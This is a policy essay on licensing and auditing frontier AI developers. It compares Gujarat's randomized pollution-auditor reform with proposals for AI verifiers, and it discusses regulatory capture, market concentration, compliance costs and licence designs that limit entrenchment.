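Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report their readings to the state regulator. The rules had sensible safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

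The safeguards failed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

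The researchers then worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

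Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Duflo and colleagues report that the new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which the research summary describes as 28%, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Water pollution fell by 0.3 standard deviations but air pollution by only about 0.05, even though auditors had lied so often about particulates. Water was a higher priority for the regulator. Honest reports seem to have helped mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. It could act forcefully, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity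 to almost 10% of the plants, at least temporarily.

Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with occasional checks. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

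### Who would pay the AI verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, each of the largest developers would apparently choose and pay its own government-licensed verifier, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them each year. A developer that joined one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

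| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | FRONTIER Act, July text | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The developer, from a licensed pool | The developer, from a licensed pool |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | A Commerce Department official | A government commission, through periodic audits |
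| What a bad auditor risks | Certification, in theory | Lower pay as well as certification | Its licence | Its licence, and every client's legal protection |

An AI verifier could be under more pressure than a pollution auditor. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client meant losing about 7% of its possible work. A verifier with two equally large AI clients would lose half its income if one left. And if the verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk, the government might shut down the product that funded its fees.

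The bill's main protection is the threat that a verifier will lose its licence, but often this would happen only after a failure has come to light. For a catastrophe that may be too late, and neither a small verifier nor the developer could pay for the damage. Congress's auditor, GAO, would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry and recommend improvements, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. This provision would not let GAO change who hired the verifiers.

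Ball anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Under Ball's proposal, if one company's model caused a major harm and its regulator had been negligent, the commission could revoke that regulator's licence, and all of its other clients would lose their legal protection too. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax regulator. But the threat weakens as a private regulator grows. If most of the industry used the same one, revoking its licence would expose nearly every major developer to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. Ball also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who have worked in the industry.

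Congress could copy Gujarat more closely by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers at random from the licensed pool, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of their tests without notice. This should work fairly well for tests such as whether a model can break into a practice network. It would work less well for weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, because the second team would have no objectively correct result to compare with the verifier's. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, each verifier would also deal with the same few companies year after year, even with random assignment.

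### AI companies' influence on policy

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In fifteen interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies persuade officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in thirteen interviews, and in ten they mentioned influence over academics, who often need companies' money and computers. In nine, they mentioned companies' control of information about their own systems.

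Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One expert thought that developers did not yet aim to do this because they had not succeeded commercially, a reason that no longer applies to the leading developers. Most of the experts also thought that American AI policy had not been captured, although the country had few AI rules to capture at the time.

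Industry lobbies on AI far more than other groups do. The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with the industry.

Companies and their investors have since spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that favours light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

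The effect of this spending is harder to show. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, the governor negotiated changes that cut both maximums by 90%. One would expect the industry to weaken a conduct rule this way, but the governor may also have wanted to match California's law.

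*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 examples of behaviour that fits known patterns of capture in 100 news articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. It sometimes does, and a company can make that argument honestly. The count is useful for identifying tactics but is poor evidence of how much influence succeeded. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition of capture, which requires industry influence to produce a policy that harms the public.

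### When companies ask for regulation

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. The suspicion is reasonable, since Stigler expected companies to seek regulation that protected them. One expert in the 2024 interviews suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while competitors have to catch up.

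Amodei replied to the 2025 accusation in a public statement, pointing out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which spares smaller companies its heavier duties, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. This fairly answers the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small companies, but it applies less to the few rivals big enough to compete at the frontier. The case for the November plan is that a developer who slows down alone loses ground to the others, while a law can slow all of them. A company could sincerely want such a law and also benefit from it.

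Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that complain of capture to defeat regulation. Sacks, a technology investor, reportedly telephoned the president in May before the president dropped the broader order on AI. If lobbying by people with money at stake is a reason to distrust Amodei's proposal, it is also a reason to distrust the decision to drop the order.

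The most useful evidence that a company sincerely supports regulation is its support for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. Anthropic's proposal for a lower compute threshold may be an example, although the prediction that it would affect Anthropic more than most competitors is Anthropic's own. Private lobbying is also evidence because, as Wei and colleagues note, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The weak draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is therefore evidence against the company's sincerity. Legislators could learn more if companies had to publish the draft text they send to lawmakers.

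Voluntary compliance is a weaker test. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, but that gap would surprise neither a cynic nor someone who believes that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. It would be more revealing to ask Anthropic and its rivals whether they would let the government choose their verifiers and have a second team repeat the tests. These checks would add no burden for newcomers if only the largest developers had to pay for them, and they would make a lenient verifier much less useful to those developers.

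## Whether licensing would entrench the leading AI companies

How much protection a licence would give the leading AI companies depends on how hard it already is to enter the business.

### The market without a licence

There is no agreed count of frontier developers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantial sellers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Many more companies make open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one index of general ability were closed and the next four were open.

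Most of the money goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI, so a leader can lose its place quickly, though in this case the rival was already very rich.

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $175 million if an hour on an H100 chip costs $2.50. It would take about 70 million chip-hours at 40% of the chip's full speed. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, nearly 300 times as much. The rest pays for experiments, other training runs and answering customers' questions. A newcomer that could afford one run would therefore still lack what the leading companies learned from their experiments about how to do it well.

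Chips are scarce too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, most of it rented. If the two kept expanding a third faster than the world's supply, they would have about 80% within five years. Google owns about a quarter of the supply and rents much of it out, so a start-up may have to rent chips from a competitor. Even Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from its rival xAI.

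Despite these advantages, the leaders are not far ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was shorter, at 64 days, when it came out in early November.

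The gap may be wider than that. Epoch AI puts the average since January at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public benchmarks therefore probably make open models look better than they are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

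On any of these estimates, the leaders' customers are paying for models a few months ahead of the open ones. Open models limit what the leaders can charge for older models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points and cost 60% as much. A licence would entrench the leaders most if it weakened competition from open models.

### What compliance would cost

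The need for money, chips and experienced researchers would keep most companies out of frontier AI development whether or not a licence was required. Licensing would add the cost of applying and complying, the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal.

Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million a year, enough for 20 staff at $300,000 each and $4 million of outside tests, security and lawyers. These figures are invented, but the comparison between large and small companies doesn't depend much on the exact amount. The table shows the cost of compliance as a share of a year's training budget under three assumptions.

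| How the cost varies with size | $1 billion budget | $50 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pay $10 million | 1% | 20% |
| The large company pays $50 million and the small one $10 million | 5% | 20% |
| Each pays $2 million plus 0.5% of its budget | 0.7% | 4.5% |

A 20% cost matters less than its size suggests. If the small company took the $10 million out of its training budget, it would have a fifth less computing power. At the sixfold yearly improvement in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make up for that in about 45 days. The large company would lose about two days.

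The threshold for the licence matters more than the exact cost. On the same assumptions about chips, $50 million buys about 3 × 10^25 operations. A training run of that size would need a licence under ControlAI's plan, which starts at 10^25, but not under one that used California's threshold of 10^26. The smallest run that ControlAI would license costs about $17 million, so a $10 million compliance bill would raise its cost by more than half. Toner and Fist saw it as an advantage of compute thresholds that they exempt smaller developers, but a threshold does this only if it is high.

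A licence based on capability would become more of a barrier over time. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while the cost of training a model with any given ability fell about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a $175 million model would cost $175,000 to reproduce. Thousands of companies could afford the training but not a $10 million compliance bill, so the licence would become the main barrier for them. Whether that was entrenchment or sensible caution would depend on how dangerous the ability turned out to be.

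### The cost of waiting

Licensing delays could hurt a newcomer much more than the cost of compliance. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and, according to Raschka's figures, Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index by 11 November.

If a start-up had finished a model as good as Fable 5 on the day Fable 5 launched and then waited ten months for approval, as the maker of a typical new drug does, it could start selling in April 2027. By then Anthropic would have replaced Fable 5 at least twice, and since 1 December anyone could have downloaded Ergo, which is about as good. Prices would have fallen too. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 88%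 over ten months.

If each new model needed approval, established companies and newcomers would both have to wait, but an established company could support itself by selling its older models. A developer licence would give the established company a larger advantage, because it would already have its licence and only the newcomer would have to wait.

The leading American companies have good reason to dislike a slow licensing office, even one that keeps out start-ups. If approval held back their new models for ten months, foreign developers outside the system could catch up with the models Americans were allowed to sell. They might not catch up completely, because they learn partly from the leaders' releases, which would also be delayed.

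### Who would be shut out and who would escape

Licensing would most obviously hurt start-ups with one good idea and no income, but universities and public projects could also have trouble. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A compute licence as broad as ControlAI's would cover many such computers, and a university might decide that research on large models was no longer worth the paperwork.

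Open-weight developers have a different problem, which money can't always solve. A regulator can order a company to monitor its customers or withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can do either once strangers have downloaded the weights. A licence that required developers to be able to do both for every model would in effect ban open release, for Amazon as well as for a small laboratory. It would also affect groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists among those that publish their training data and code so that others can study or reproduce the work. A regulator could reduce the damage by allowing open release of any model no more dangerous than those already available to download.

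An American licence would not reach every developer with a dangerous model, because an American licensing office could not stop a Chinese company from training one. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues, yet the best open-weight model is Chinese. They also report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

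Small training runs could also escape licensing. A developer can train a model on a larger model's answers, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. The copy may be less capable than the original but still dangerous, and its training could easily stay below a compute threshold.

Those gaps would put pressure on the government to extend the licence, for example by banning American businesses from using unlicensed foreign models. Such a ban would protect the leading companies much more than the original licence would, because it would remove their cheapest competitors. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Without a ban, a licence would protect OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from new American companies, and American customers could still choose Kimi.

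### Conduct rules can favour large companies too

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is a conduct rule that has limited how companies handle personal data since May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

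One week after enforcement began, websites used about 15% fewer suppliers, and they were more likely to keep the big ones. Concentration across the whole market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500, so websites still had plenty of choice. The rise was larger in advertising, at 25%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

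Websites may have thought that a large supplier was more likely to obey the law, or just that it had the better product. Businesses that buy AI could reason the same way. Under the national registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, a hospital could be fined for using a model whose developer had broken the rules. Its lawyers would probably prefer Anthropic or OpenAI to a start-up with a three-person compliance department. California exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, but the exemption doesn't make their customers less cautious.

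By the end of 2018, the increase in concentration had disappeared from the market as a whole, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Websites had also gone back to using about as many suppliers as before. Johnson and colleagues are less sure about these later figures, because they had no good comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

Regulators hardly enforced the law against this industry in 2018 and fined no one in it until the end of 2020. Strict enforcement might have made the concentration last, or it might have hurt Google and Facebook more than their smaller competitors. The study has no data on prices, so it can't show that the large suppliers used their bigger share to charge more. The study is good evidence that a conduct rule can push customers towards large companies, at least for a while, but not that the effect is as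 large or as lasting as an entry control's.

The design of the penalties may also have mattered. Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, so these sites were risking a lot for a little European business. The EU's AI Act has similar penalties. A small developer might decide that its few European customers weren't worth the risk, particularly since the maximum fine is at least €15 million, which is 30% of revenue for a company with revenue of €50 million.

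### Fewer companies to supervise

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome a more concentrated market. A regulator with 100 expert examiners could assign 20 to each of five companies but only two to each of 50. With fewer developers, there are fewer sets of weights to steal, and it's easier for everyone to agree on precautions. In the racing model, fewer teams also usually means less danger.

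One argument against licensing is that the few companies it protected would become very powerful. According to the Brookings article, broadcasters used the economic power their licences gave them to gain political power. Frontier AI companies might have more influence than broadcasters did if much of the economy came to depend on their models. A regulator might therefore find it easier to inspect five companies than 50, but harder to punish them. A president who wanted to misuse AI would also need to pressure fewer companies.

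For now, limiting the number of developers would gain little. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers, which is few enough to supervise, and a regulator can watch the largest most closely without keeping others out. If training became so cheap that hundreds of companies could build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, no regulator could supervise them all well, and the case for keeping some of them out would be much stronger. But entry control might not work by then, because cheap training is also easy to hide.

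### Designs that limit entrenchment

A government can require approval without limiting how many approvals it grants. The Federal Communications Commission sets standards for every device that emits a radio signal. The Brookings article gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet the commission's standards. The commission did not consider whether there was a need for another toy.

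The table lists seven ways to make an AI licence more like that toy's approval. Each responds to something that went wrong in hospitals, transport or the federal government's handling of AI in 2026, and each has a drawback.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Possible cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| No need test | The Civil Aeronautics Board admitted none of 79 companies that applied to become trunk airlines | The state can't cap the number of companies in a race |
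| No right for competitors to intervene | Kentucky denied 57% of opposed hospital applications in full review, against 16% of the others | Officials may miss a flaw that a competitor would have noticed |
| Published criteria | AI developers could not look up what federal reviewers expected | Developers may prepare for the test without making the model safer |
| A deadline for decisions | Connecticut set no maximum number of rounds of questions for hospital applicants | Overworked officials may approve something they haven't properly examined |
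| Fees that rise with spending | Consultants and appeals could cost a small clinic as much as a hospital chain | The regulator depends on the largest companies for its income |
| Expiry dates | Hospital laws outlasted the payment system that had justified them | Protection may lapse while the danger is growing |
| Court review | Anthropic had no quick way to contest the June order | Companies sue over refusals, so officials may lean towards approval |

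Leaving out the need test is the most important of these and probably has the fewest drawbacks. The law should say that officials can't refuse a developer because of how many already exist. Otherwise, they could bring back the need test by calling it a test of fitness. If the government wanted to slow a race, it could still limit how fast every company moved, as Amodei proposes.

Competitors sometimes know things that officials don't, as Amazon may have before the June shutdown. The regulator could accept evidence from a competitor as it would from anyone else, and show it to the applicant for a response. It would not let the competitor demand a hearing or appeal the decision, because those rights are how the competitor's veto causes so much delay.

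To discourage applicants from preparing only for specific test tasks, the regulator could keep the tasks secret and change them often. It could still publish the dangers it tests for and the standard for passing, so that applicants would know what to work on. Some standards would still depend on judgement, so publishing them would not make the regulator's decisions fully predictable.

If the regulator missed its deadline, the applicant could receive a provisional licence to train models no more capable than the best existing open-weight models, instead of being automatically approved or refused. On Raschka's figures, a newcomer would be about three months behind the leaders while it waited. The added risk would be small because anyone, including criminals, can already download a model that capable. The risk would grow if the newcomer used the time to develop better methods and then failed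 to protect them.

License fees are easy to scale to a company's size. At 0.2% of spending, the rate Massachusetts charges for hospital projects, a developer with a $1 billion budget would pay $2 million and one with a $50 million budget would pay $100,000. But the fee is a small part of the cost of compliance. The government could do more for small companies by using large companies' fees to pay for everyone's safety tests. It should be much more reluctant to relax security rules for small companies, since weights stolen from them are just as dangerous.

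Expiry dates can apply to the licence or to the law. A licence that expires after a few years and can't be sold would not become a valuable asset like a trucking right or a taxi medallion, but it would also give a company less to lose by breaking the rules. If the licensing law expired, legislators would have to decide whether it was still useful. Established companies would lobby them each time, perhaps for a weaker law or for one that was harder on newcomers. Congress could reduce the danger of a lapse by making only the licence requirement temporary and keeping the duties on testing, security and incident reports permanent.

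Courts need to be able to review approvals as well as refusals. A rejected company has money and a reason to sue, while the people endangered by a lax approval may not know about it. The law could let independent researchers or public-interest groups challenge an approval, with strict limits to stop competitors from suing through them. It could also keep a refusal on safety grounds in force until the court rules, provided the court must rule within weeks. A start-up could still run out of money in that time, but lifting the refusal early could allow the release of a dangerous model, which a court can't undo.
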